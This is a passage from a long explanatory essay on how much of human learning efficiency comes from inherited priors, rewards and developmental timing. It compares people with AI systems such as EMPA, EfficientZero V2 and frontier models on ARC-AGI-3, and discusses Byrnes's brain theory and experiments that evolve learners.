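| Plain blocks instead of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
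| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Gravity pulling sideways | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
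| All the main visual cues masked | over 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

When plain blocks replaced the pictures, players could no longer tell what the key was for. Nearly everyone in the original game reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so without the pictures. Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the monster, slowed people down even more.

Players did worse when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they couldn't tell what the objects were. An object shown as a plain block still stood out, and players treated it as somewhere worth going. When decoys covered the platforms, players could no longer pick out where to go. Visual similarity mattered almost as much. When the background concealed which surfaces could hold the character up, a player who found one usable platform could still recognize the others by their texture. This was no longer possible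 when each platform and ladder had its own texture.

With all these cues masked, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, because the people who gave up were presumably struggling most.

### A program without those assumptions

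The redrawn games might have been harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. The only reward came at the end, and a standard learning method hadn't come close to reaching it after 10 million steps. The program that succeeded also received a reward for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict, a simple kind of curiosity.

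Masking the objects' meaning, their locations or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to this program, which had no built-in knowledge of keys or ladders. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the prior built into its convolutional network, so the program did start with one useful assumption. However, the averages cover only successful runs, so they would not show whether a change made the program fail more often.

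In the simplest game of the study, people needed about 3,000 actions and the program about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Masking all the visual cues in the larger game slowed people about 11-fold. If the same factor applied to the simplest game, people would need about 33,000 actions, and the program would still need about 120 times as many. This is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that the masked cues account for a modest part of the gap.

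The rest could come from a better way of learning or from assumptions that the masking left in place, such as the expectation that things fall. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with gravity reversed and the keys scrambled. They had great trouble finishing it themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Priors can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal, and missed rewards hidden in empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

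### Supplying the assumptions in advance

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built human assumptions into a program instead of removing them from a game. The program, EMPA, starts with assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. It assumes that objects of one kind behave alike, that some objects chase or avoid others, and that events such as pushing or destroying happen only on contact.

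EMPA's task is to work out which rules a game follows. It begins with every possible set of rules equally likely and then favours those that best predict what it sees:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ),

where θ is a set of rules, s is the sequence of game states and a is the sequence of actions. EMPA seeks out contact between kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, and it plans by simulating the game under the likeliest rules.

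For games with ten kinds of object, EMPA has more than 3.6 × 10^37 sets of rules to choose from. Specifying one of them takes only about 125 bits, though, and a single collision can make a large share of them unlikely. A network that starts from random connections has to use the same experience to learn that objects exist at all.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each. Every object appeared as a block of a single colour, so people had no pictures to help them either. Efficiency depended on how many levels a player completed and in how few steps. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and higher than people's on about two-thirds. DDQN, a well-known deep-learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where players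 must find a key and escape moving creatures, people and EMPA completed every level within 500 steps. DDQN needed 100,000 steps to complete four levels and hadn't reached the fifth after a million.

Knowledge of objects was not enough. EMPA failed to win many games when the researchers replaced its directed exploration with mostly random moves or removed parts of its planner. People may therefore come to a new game knowing which experiments to try, as well as how things behave.

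The result shows that engineers can write useful priors by hand, without a search like evolution's. But the test was unusually favourable because EMPA describes rules in a subset of the language the games were written in, so the correct rules were usually among its options from the start. The real world comes with no such language, and Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work where the options fit less well.

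### Learning in two hours without them

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a more general method that starts without knowledge of objects or goals. The method played 26 Atari games, with 100,000 decisions in each, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play gets 0 and a human baseline gets 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. It beat the human score on 15 of the games.

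The program learns a model that predicts what each action will do and what reward will follow. Before acting, it runs 16 short simulations in this model. For each new step of play, it also trains on 256 remembered moments, so on average it trains on each moment about 256 times. If every review includes a new search with 16 simulations, the program runs about 4,000 simulations for each step of actual play.

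This is a clear case of using more computation to learn from less experience. Wang and colleagues measured the computation on a simulated walking task, not on Atari. Choosing one action took only 4.7 × 10^7 FLOP, but training for 100,000 steps took 2.7 hours on a server with eight graphics cards. At the cards' rated speed for ordinary arithmetic, that is up to about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or 3 × 10^13 per step. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 7 × 10^18 FLOP in two hours. Atari's images probably require more computation than the walking task, but the program's rehearsal doesn't obviously take more computation than two hours of brain activity.

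EfficientZero V2 still did very badly on some games. It scored 100 on Private Eye, where the human score is 69,571, and 1,974 on Seaquest, where the human score is 42,055. It scored 0 on Freeway, where the original EfficientZero scored 21.8 and the human score is 29.6. In Private Eye and Freeway, a player must make a long series of good moves before earning any points. A program that starts with no information about the goal can use up its two hours of play without discovering it.

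Two hours is also longer than people need. Tsividis and colleagues note that people become competent at Atari-style games within minutes. EfficientZero V2 supports the rival view to the extent that it is a general learner, designed by engineers, that needs little experience in many games. It mostly fails where people's expectations would help.

### ARC-AGI-3

Commercial games favour people because their designers fill them with things people already know. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that test designers should list the priors their tests assume, so that people and machines can be compared fairly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since applied this idea to video games in a test described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

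Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and comes with no instructions. The games rely on players' understanding of objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person solves every one. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

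The score for a level is (h/a)^2, where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the player takes. A player who takes ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so a player who matched the baseline on the first of five levels in every game, and then failed, would score 6.7%. At the test's release in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

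By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If it had been equally efficient on every level, that score would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human baseline. This was with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize also says Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, which could only be true of the second set-up. The news site EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two scores in late October.

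The large effect of the harness suggests that earlier models lacked memory as much as they lacked priors. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and condensing histories tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the harness can't explain the whole rise. Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so Astra did eight times as well under the same conditions.

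ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. EMPA's designers had to supply such a language. Astra presumably learned to create one through training that included a vast amount of human writing, which is full of objects, goals and explanations of games. If so, a machine can get useful priors from human writing without rerunning evolution, though that writing came from brains that evolution produced.

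Direct practice is another possible explanation. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which leaves little for it to work out during the test. The foundation believes this happened, by accident or design, with its two earlier tests. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's code for colours, although its instructions hadn't mentioned it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but doesn't rule it out. Astra's score therefore can't show how much of its skill came from general knowledge and how much from practice on similar games.

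The score also excludes anything that happened before the game began and any thinking between moves. Astra's two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000 for 55 games, or several hundred dollars a game. The human testers earned roughly $14 a game, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### Inherited or learned in childhood

All of these experiments compare machines with adults, so they measure how much an adult's priors help but can't separate the contribution of genes from that of experience. Some of the priors are certainly learned, since no gene specifies that a key opens a door.

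Dubey and colleagues found that the most valuable priors also appear earliest in life. Infants have a basic notion of objects at two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognize individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. This order would make sense if evolution had supplied the most useful priors, but also if infants learn the most widely useful regularities first because they meet them most often. The chick experiments showed that a general learner can pick up a lot in a single week.

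The ARC Prize Foundation describes the same priors in two ways. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the test one of "innate reasoning rather than acquired knowledge", but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, says children acquire these priors, typically before the age of four. Tsividis and colleagues attribute people's assumptions to a combination of evolution, development and culture, and treat the origin of those assumptions as an open question.

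The amount of computation needed to replace these priors depends greatly on whether children learn or inherit them. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 17,000 hours, during which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If children learn the priors by a general method, an engineer who had that method could obtain them with about the same amount of computation, which is less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek's larger model used in its main training run. If children inherit them, the engineer would need another source, and experiments on adults don't provide an estimate of how much computation it would take to find one.

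## Innate rewards and developmental timing in Byrnes's account of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, theorizes that about 90% of the brain by volume starts out producing nothing useful and improves through lifetime learning. In his account, the rest contains innate reflexes and rewards, which guide what the larger part learns.

Byrnes sets out his account in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of online posts he revised in January 2026. In the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he argues that the cortex, the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions) and the cerebellum learn from scratch. He defines these regions broadly enough to include the hippocampus, which stores memories, and the amygdala, which is involved in fear.

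In Byrnes's account, a brain region learns from scratch if its signals at first help the animal no more often than random signals would. He compares such regions to memory, which is valuable to an adult but useless to a newborn with nothing to remember. These regions still have innate learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, none of which has to be simple. A cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts would still fit his definition. So even if the cortex learns from scratch, engineers may not be able to replace it easily. The rival view also depends on the learning algorithm being simple enough for people to work out.

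The remaining part, which Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Mice flee looming shapes because one brainstem circuit detects them and connects directly to another that makes the animal run. Some of these circuits change with experience, but only in narrow ways. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it has won many fights, which requires little more than counting wins.

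The steering subsystem also contains the innate reward functions. In *Two subsystems*, the third post, Byrnes uses them to explain how similar learning algorithms can produce very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining status.

### From a flinch to a fear of spiders

Genes can't connect fear directly to the concept of a spider, because that concept forms during life and the neurons that represent it aren't in a predictable place. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own sensory processing. For vision, it uses the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that detects simple cues such as sudden movement.

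Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organization Convergent Research, gave an example in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). When something small and dark moves quickly towards a person's body, the superior colliculus detects it, and the person flinches and receives a negative reward. A group of neurons in the amygdala receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch. *Big picture of motivation*, a later post in Byrnes's series, places such predictors in the striatum and related structures, and describes their learning as supervised. In Marblestone's example, the flinch supplies the right answer a fraction of a second after the prediction.

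A standard textbook rule shows how this could work:

change in w = η × (f − p) × x,

where x is the activity of a cortical neuron, w is the strength of its connection to the predictor, and p is the prediction. The value of f is 1 if a flinch follows and 0 otherwise, and η is the learning rate. Suppose that a neuron responding to spiders is the only active input, its connection starts at zero, and η is 0.2. After five encounters that end in a flinch, the connection has a strength of 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67.

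Later, someone tells the person that there is a spider on their back. The words activate the same cortical neuron, the predictor responds, and the person recoils even though the superior colliculus has detected nothing. The genome only had to specify a crude detector, a reaction, and a predictor connected to both the reaction and the cortex.

Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, according to Marblestone's Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Similar circuits could extend laughter from tickling to jokes, or shame from a parent's angry face to a professional mistake.

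An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge fits this account well. They taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. They then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. The rats went straight to the lever, before they had tasted the salt while craving it. A predictor of saltiness, combined with an innate rule that makes salt attractive when the body needs it, would explain why the rats needed no new practice. Other forms of planning could also produce this result.

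A 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, which Marblestone also cites, provides less direct support. It started with a simple cue for one object setting another in motion, used that cue to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to learn where people were looking. Fruit flies also have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send teaching signals to different compartments of their learning centre. Marblestone considers the details of Byrnes's theory far from proven.

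If the theory is right, complex motives could take up little room in the genome. Patel suggests that a thousand reward functions might need only a thousand lines of code. At 50 characters a line, that is 50 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of the genome's functional DNA. This understates what the genome must encode a little, since a line of code can use an existing vision system, while the genome also has to specify the superior colliculus.

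### The genome as source code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes compares the genome to the source code for training a program, lifetime learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained program. Evolution corresponds to the engineers who write the code, which is a different role from the one it has in the hidden-cost argument.

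Byrnes rejects the analogy that treats training as a rerun of evolution, in which an automated search produces a complete AGI and nobody understands how it learns. He thinks engineers are more likely to design the learning algorithm themselves and leave only adjustable settings to an automated search. He points out that the Wright brothers studied birds but didn't breed flying machines, and that people wrote all the well-known learning algorithms by hand.

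Byrnes also argues that this division of labour makes sense because automated search is best at producing programs that are complicated but quick to run. An image classifier, for example, has to capture many details about how things look but can be tested thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few general principles, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things, but a single run may take weeks on a supercomputer. Giving each of a million candidate algorithms a human lifetime's computation would take 10^30 FLOP, although short tests might eliminate most of the bad ones.

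Byrnes's historical evidence is weaker than his argument about how much computation a search would take. When he wrote in 2021, few people had enough computation to search for learning algorithms on a large scale, so most successful ones were bound to be designed by hand. Researchers have since had some success with learning rules found by automated search. The historical record also includes only algorithms that people managed to find, so it would look much the same so far if the brain relied on a dozen tricks that work only in combination.

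Byrnes has other reasons to expect simplicity. People invented quantum mechanics, which has no counterpart in the lives of their ancestors, and he finds it hard to see how a large collection of special-purpose tricks could have done that. The cortex has about 180 distinguishable areas, but engineers could copy their arrangement from neuroscience. Some of the brain's structure also seems dispensable, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage and people can live independently without a cerebellum.

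These arguments make a general algorithm plausible but don't show how long it would take to find. Byrnes says that understanding these regions well enough to build an AGI might take five years or a hundred. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) says that a satisfactory explanation must match a general-purpose learning method known to scale to human-level intelligence, run on known brain circuits, and account for how each mechanism works. Researchers can check the second and third requirements against the brain, but the first assumes that the cortex runs a general-purpose method.

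### Evidence for a cortex that learns from scratch

The cortex looks broadly similar whether it handles vision, language or movement. Its layers vary in thickness and its cells vary in shape, and older regions have three layers where newer ones have six, but the change from three to six is gradual. Byrnes thinks this gradual change suggests a single algorithm with different settings, because two unrelated algorithms would have no working intermediates. If the circuitry is much the same everywhere, learning is the obvious explanation for why different areas do such different things.

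Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this idea by rerouting vision in newborn ferrets. The researchers damaged the normal destinations of nerve fibres from the eye and removed the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. Many neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, and they formed a map like the one in visual cortex, though less orderly.

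The ferrets could also use these signals. Sur's group rewired one side of each ferret's brain, then trained the animal through the normal side to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light. Auditory cortex can therefore learn to process visual signals, which is strong evidence that input shapes what a cortical area does. But vision through the rewired cortex was less sharp, so some innate differences between areas may affect how well they learn.

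Another argument concerns granule cells, the tiny neurons that make up most of the cerebellum. Byrnes thinks they mix incoming signals in many random combinations, some of which happen to be useful to the cells that learn from them. An adult has about 50 billion granule cells, far too many for the genome to list their connections. A compact rule could still generate those connections, but genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells, which suggests chance plays a part. The next layer can't use randomly mixed signals until it has learned what they mean.

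Evidence from newborns is harder to interpret. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over a baby's eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains it over the first year or more. If so, the brainstem produces the useful movements of newborns. But a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and may have learned some things in the womb. Psychologists also still disagree about whether newborns who stick out their tongues are copying an adult or reacting to anything interesting.

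### Structure that appears before experience

The cortex has some organization before any sensory experience. In 2025, a group led by Tal Sharf at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported that neurons in human brain organoids repeatedly fired in consistent sequences. Organoids have no eyes or ears, so the sequences must have come from how the tissue grows and from its own activity.

Genes also mark out the areas of the cortex in advance. In mouse embryos, the protein Emx2 is most concentrated towards the back of the cortex and Pax6 towards the front. Mice without Emx2 develop smaller visual areas and larger frontal ones. Many regional patterns of gene activity still form in mutant mice whose cortex receives no fibres from the thalamus.

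Brain scans show that babies only a few months old already have areas that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. But when Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys that never saw a face, they did not develop face areas. These monkeys also looked more at hands than at faces, unlike the Japanese macaques that preferred faces after a similar upbringing. In other monkeys, scanned within weeks of birth, Arcaro and Livingstone found an orderly map of the visual field throughout the visual cortex. Inherited wiring may therefore determine where a face area can form, while seeing faces causes it to form.

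Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker argue that the cortex contains specialized mechanisms with innate content. Zador's view that the brain is largely innate also conflicts with learning from scratch, though Byrnes objects that Zador doesn't consider that the cortex might differ from the brainstem.

Most of these findings don't contradict Byrnes, because an orderly firing sequence or a map of the visual field needn't help the animal at first. But his definition can't settle how much evolution contributed, because an elaborate wiring plan might save a learner a great deal of data even if the cortex initially produced nothing useful. The ferret experiments suggest that a cortical area can do without much of its usual wiring plan, but they don't show how much more slowly it learns as a result.

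### What rewards add to learning speed

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have paid too much attention to architectures and learning rules, and too little to the objectives they train networks on. Language models, for example, mostly learn to predict the next token. Marblestone suspects evolution gave different brain areas many loss functions and switched them on at different ages, forming a curriculum. These training signals, rather than the starting connections of the cortex, may contain most of what evolution found.

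Marblestone cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues. They found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem have a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. Marblestone argues that innate circuits need distinct cells because each cell must carry molecules that determine which others it connects to, while a learning region can repeat a few types many times. The finding supports the division between learning and steering, but many of the unusual cells control breathing, hormones or body temperature, and the survey doesn't show how many of them train the cortex.

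Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone relies on, disagrees with him about what it implies for efficiency. He thinks people can do things that language models can't, such as building an innovative company from nothing, but not because of their reward functions. In his view, a fairly simple reward function would be enough for an AI far more capable than people, if it had the right learning algorithm.

Experiments with artificial learners show how much difference rewards can make. In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto simulated a small world with food in one place and water in another, where an animal couldn't eat while thirsty. They measured its fitness only by how much of its life it spent not hungry. They then tested many reward functions, giving a simple learner a whole life with each. The best gave some reward for not being thirsty, even though thirst didn't count towards fitness.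 A learner rewarded only for eating had to discover the value of water indirectly.

In another of their worlds, boxes contained no food until the second half of the animal's life. The best reward functions gave the animal reward for opening boxes from the beginning, so it had learned how to open them by the time food appeared. Such a reward resembles an innate enjoyment of play.

Programmers make similar improvements by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that a reward given only for success is often too rare to learn from, so experts replace it with more frequent rewards that they adjust by trial and error. These can become a poor substitute for the real goal. Evolved rewards can fail in the same way, as a taste for sugar does where sugar is abundant. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern describes fitness as a slow but accurate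 test that trains a faster, possibly mistaken one.

Curiosity is the best-tested example. As in Private Eye, points are rare in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program scored zero after the equivalent of about 38 days of play. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind trained a similar program with and without a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. After the same amount of play, the program had explored 15 rooms with the bonus and two without it.

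Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, used a more elaborate form of this bonus:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward.

The novelty reward was high for situations that were new in the current game or unusual over the program's whole training. Agent57 learned a range of strategies with different values of β, some more exploratory than others, and chose among them as it played. It was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge.

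But it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play. In 2022, DeepMind introduced a successor that reached the same standard with 390 million frames, or about 75 days. The successor kept the novelty rewards, which had made the hardest games learnable. Most of the 200-fold gain in sample efficiency came from improving how the program learned from its experience.

That pattern favours Byrnes, at least for rewards of this kind. Such rewards help most when a learner has to find useful experience for itself. A language model doesn't have to, because people have already written and collected the text. A lack of curiosity therefore can't explain why it needs so much text.

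Marblestone's proposal is harder to judge because it covers more than rewards. He suggests, among other things, that each area of the cortex learns to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model only predicts what comes next. This could help a learner get more from each experience. It would also be a general principle that engineers could write down, much like those Byrnes expects, so some of the disagreement may be about what to call a loss function and what to call a learning algorithm. Nobody has shown that a richer set of loss functions closes most of the gap in learning efficiency between models and people.

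### Timing

A developmental schedule can help the same learner by controlling what it learns first. For example, retinal waves may give chicks early practice in the egg. Mice also have these waves before their eyes open, and the later ones tend to move in the direction that a scene moves across the retina when an animal walks forward. A Yale University group reported in 2021 that disrupting the circuit responsible for this bias impaired the development of neurons that detect the direction of movement.

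Critical periods limit when certain kinds of learning can happen. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that closing one of a kitten's eyes for a few days at about four or five weeks of age leaves most cells in its visual cortex responding only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for much longer has little effect. The timing depends partly on inhibitory neurons. In mice, drugs that strengthen inhibition can start the period early, and mice with too little inhibition don't enter it until they receive such a drug. A few molecular signals can therefore control a change across a whole region.

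The brain also develops in stages. Sensory areas mature early, while the prefrontal cortex keeps developing into a person's twenties. This order may let areas that mature later learn from signals that are already stable, but it could also be a by-product of how brains grow.

Researchers have tested some of these ideas in artificial networks, with mixed results. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. It failed when it started with complex sentences and a full memory, but succeeded when its memory was short at first and gradually lengthened. Elman suggested that children's limited memory might help them learn language. In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut ran similar experiments and found that networks could learn the complex sentences from the start and gained no advantage from starting small.

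Later work on vision is more encouraging. Newborn babies see poorly, and Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) imitated this by training networks on blurred faces before sharp ones. These networks recognized faces across a wider range of blur than networks trained on sharp faces first, but the experiment doesn't suggest that this schedule could reduce the data needed by a factor of thousands.

Artificial networks can also develop critical periods that nobody programmed. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto blurred the images early in a network's training. If the blur lasted too long, the network never fully recovered, even after long training on sharp images. Some of the brain's sensitivity to early experience may also come from learning itself. If so, someone building a brain-like system wouldn't need to find an evolved schedule to reproduce that sensitivity.

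### What an AI builder would need

Byrnes separates the innate drives needed for general intelligence from those that only make a mind more human. In *Two subsystems*, he tentatively puts curiosity in the first group and suggests that a drive to pay attention to people, language and technology may belong there too. Without this second drive, a curious system might spend its time studying the shapes of clouds. The table adds the learning algorithm and developmental timing to his list.

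| Inherited feature | Needed for ability | Needed for human-like motives |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm and large-scale wiring | Yes, or an equivalent | Yes, to learn the concepts that motives involve |
| Curiosity | Probably, early in training | Partly |
| Attention to people and speech | Possibly | Probably |
| Sympathy, guilt and interest in status | Probably not, in Byrnes's view | Yes |
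| Hunger, pain and fear of spiders | Probably not | Partly |
| Developmental schedule | Unclear | Unclear |

The drives that Byrnes thinks necessary for ability look fairly easy to replace. Engineers can already program several forms of curiosity, and existing software recognizes speech well enough to reward a system for attending to it. Once the system knows a good deal, it may seek out information because it has learned that information is useful, and the innate drive can then be switched off. The large remaining task would be to find the learning algorithm. Byrnes expects that discovery to be compact, and this expectation is one premise of his forecast of a sudden takeoff.

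Byrnes argues that social instincts aren't needed for ability, mainly because some people with very unusual ones are highly intelligent. High-functioning sociopaths can understand science, language and even ethics without caring much about other people, which shows that an adult can be capable without ordinary sympathy. But sociopaths still take an interest in people, as Byrnes acknowledges, and they grow up learning from others. Marblestone leans towards thinking that human evolution mainly connected an existing kind of cortex to new social instincts, which made language and learning from others worthwhile. If he is right, some social drives contribute to ability as well as to character.

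Machines might still get the benefit without the instincts, because engineers can choose to train them on human language. Byrnes sees no such shortcut for human-like motives. He expects builders to ignore sympathy and guilt until they have a working AGI, and to give it whatever simple reward suits their purposes, such as increasing a bank balance. The system could then become very capable without caring about people. To copy human motives, researchers would have to understand circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that may be, in his words, "a frightfully complicated mess", and would probably need much better maps of those regions.

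## Computer experiments that evolve learners and learning rules

Byrnes expects people to design a brain-like learning algorithm by hand, as they did with all the well-known learning algorithms. The alternative is to have a computer search for one. Several such searches have now been described in enough detail to compare how much computation they used with what they found.

### How learning guides evolution

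Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built a very small model of evolution acting on learners. Each simulated organism had a network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) patterns of connections was useful. Without learning, an organism with 19 connections right did no better than one with none right, so natural selection had no gradual improvement to favour.

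One gene controlled each connection, either fixing it as present or absent or leaving it as a switch for the organism to set. Each of 1,000 organisms had 1,000 trials and set its switches at random on each one. An organism that found the useful pattern kept it, and those that found it sooner had more offspring, which inherited the genes but not the switch settings.

Suppose an organism has ten genes fixed correctly and ten open. The switches have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, so the chance of finding the right one in 1,000 trials is

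1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62.

With 11 genes correct and nine open, the chance is 0.86. Each additional correct gene now helps, although without learning it would have made no difference until all 20 were correct. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a "partial, and otherwise useless, subset of the required genes". This is the Baldwin effect, named after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could steer evolution even though what an animal learns does not enter its genes.

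The simulated population found the pattern after producing far fewer than 2^20 organisms. Evolution without learning never found it. Even if an organism had been born with the right pattern, its offspring would probably have lost it, because mating with a genetically different partner would break up the combination.

Some genes stayed open. An organism with three open switches needs about eight trials on average to learn the correct settings, so fixing one of them correctly saves about four trials out of 1,000. When learning is this fast, selection for fixing the remaining genes is very weak.

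Hinton and Nowlan's model makes evolution's search look smaller than it was. Each generation included up to a million learning trials, nearly as many as there are possible patterns. Learning reduced the number of organisms but did not obviously reduce the number of trials. Hinton and Nowlan argue that this is still a large reduction in time and energy, because a trial takes much less of both than producing an organism. But Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP counts the computation nervous systems do during life, so it already includes learning.

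The organisms also had to recognize the useful pattern when they found it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must evolve before the Baldwin effect can operate. Innate reward circuits therefore contribute to evolution's search as well as to an animal's learning. Hinton and Nowlan concede that the effect matters little if evolution can usually proceed by small improvements without learning. Evolution's success doesn't show that it can, because learning and flexible development may have created some of the gradual routes it followed.

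### Selecting networks for how well they learn

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez of Princeton University applied the same idea to networks that learn by gradient descent. eLife published their preprint with its reviews in August 2026.

The networks' main task was to learn facts about living things. Given "canary" and "can", for example, a network had to answer "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The researchers started with 100 networks and trained each for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They then bred the next generation from the three networks that performed best after training, but copied the weights those networks had before training, with small random changes, so nothing a network learned passed to its descendants.

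After 4,000 generations of evolution, a network needed 148 epochs to exceed 99% accuracy, while an unevolved network needed 1,597. The evolved networks couldn't do the task before training, and their errors at that stage had stayed level or grown over the generations. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, networks evolved in the same way kept the pole up for about five of a possible 1,000 steps, no better than untrained ones. Their choices of left or right were still more consistent than chance, and agreed more often with the choices of networks that had mastered the task.

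The evolved networks learned to separate categories at every level at once, whereas ordinary networks learned to separate plants from animals before they learned to separate birds from fish.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* appears to show clearly an evolved prior that helps only with learning, but its reviewers raised serious doubts. One asked for a null model that repeats brief training and random changes without selection. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much selection contributed.

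The published settings make this objection more pressing. The networks' weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.06. Each generation added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, these would accumulate to

0.01 × √4,000 ≈ 0.63

even if selection had no effect. The evolved networks may therefore have started training with weights about ten times larger than the unevolved ones, and larger weights can speed up learning when the original ones are very small. Shuvaev and colleagues saw something similar when their networks still learned faster than usual after they had shuffled the inherited connections.

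The same reviewer objected that the networks evolved to learn a single task, whereas evolution should prepare an animal for many. Inheriting every weight is also implausible, given how little information the genome can hold. A second reviewer noted that the method closely resembles earlier work on finding good starting weights, and suspected that evolution had only pushed the network's internal responses to different items further apart. That would make the items easier to learn without giving the network any knowledge about plants or birds.

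### When the saving repays the search

The published settings also show how much search went into this prior. If the population stayed at 100, the search used 100 × 4,000 × 100, or 40 million, epochs of training. Each later network saves 1,597 − 148 = 1,449 epochs, so the number of lifetimes needed to repay the search is

40,000,000 / 1,449 ≈ 27,600.

In the pole-balancing experiment, the population shrank from 1,000 to 10 during evolution. If the population in the main task shrank from 100 to 10 on the same schedule, the search took about 5 million epochs, and it would take about 3,500 lifetimes to save that many.

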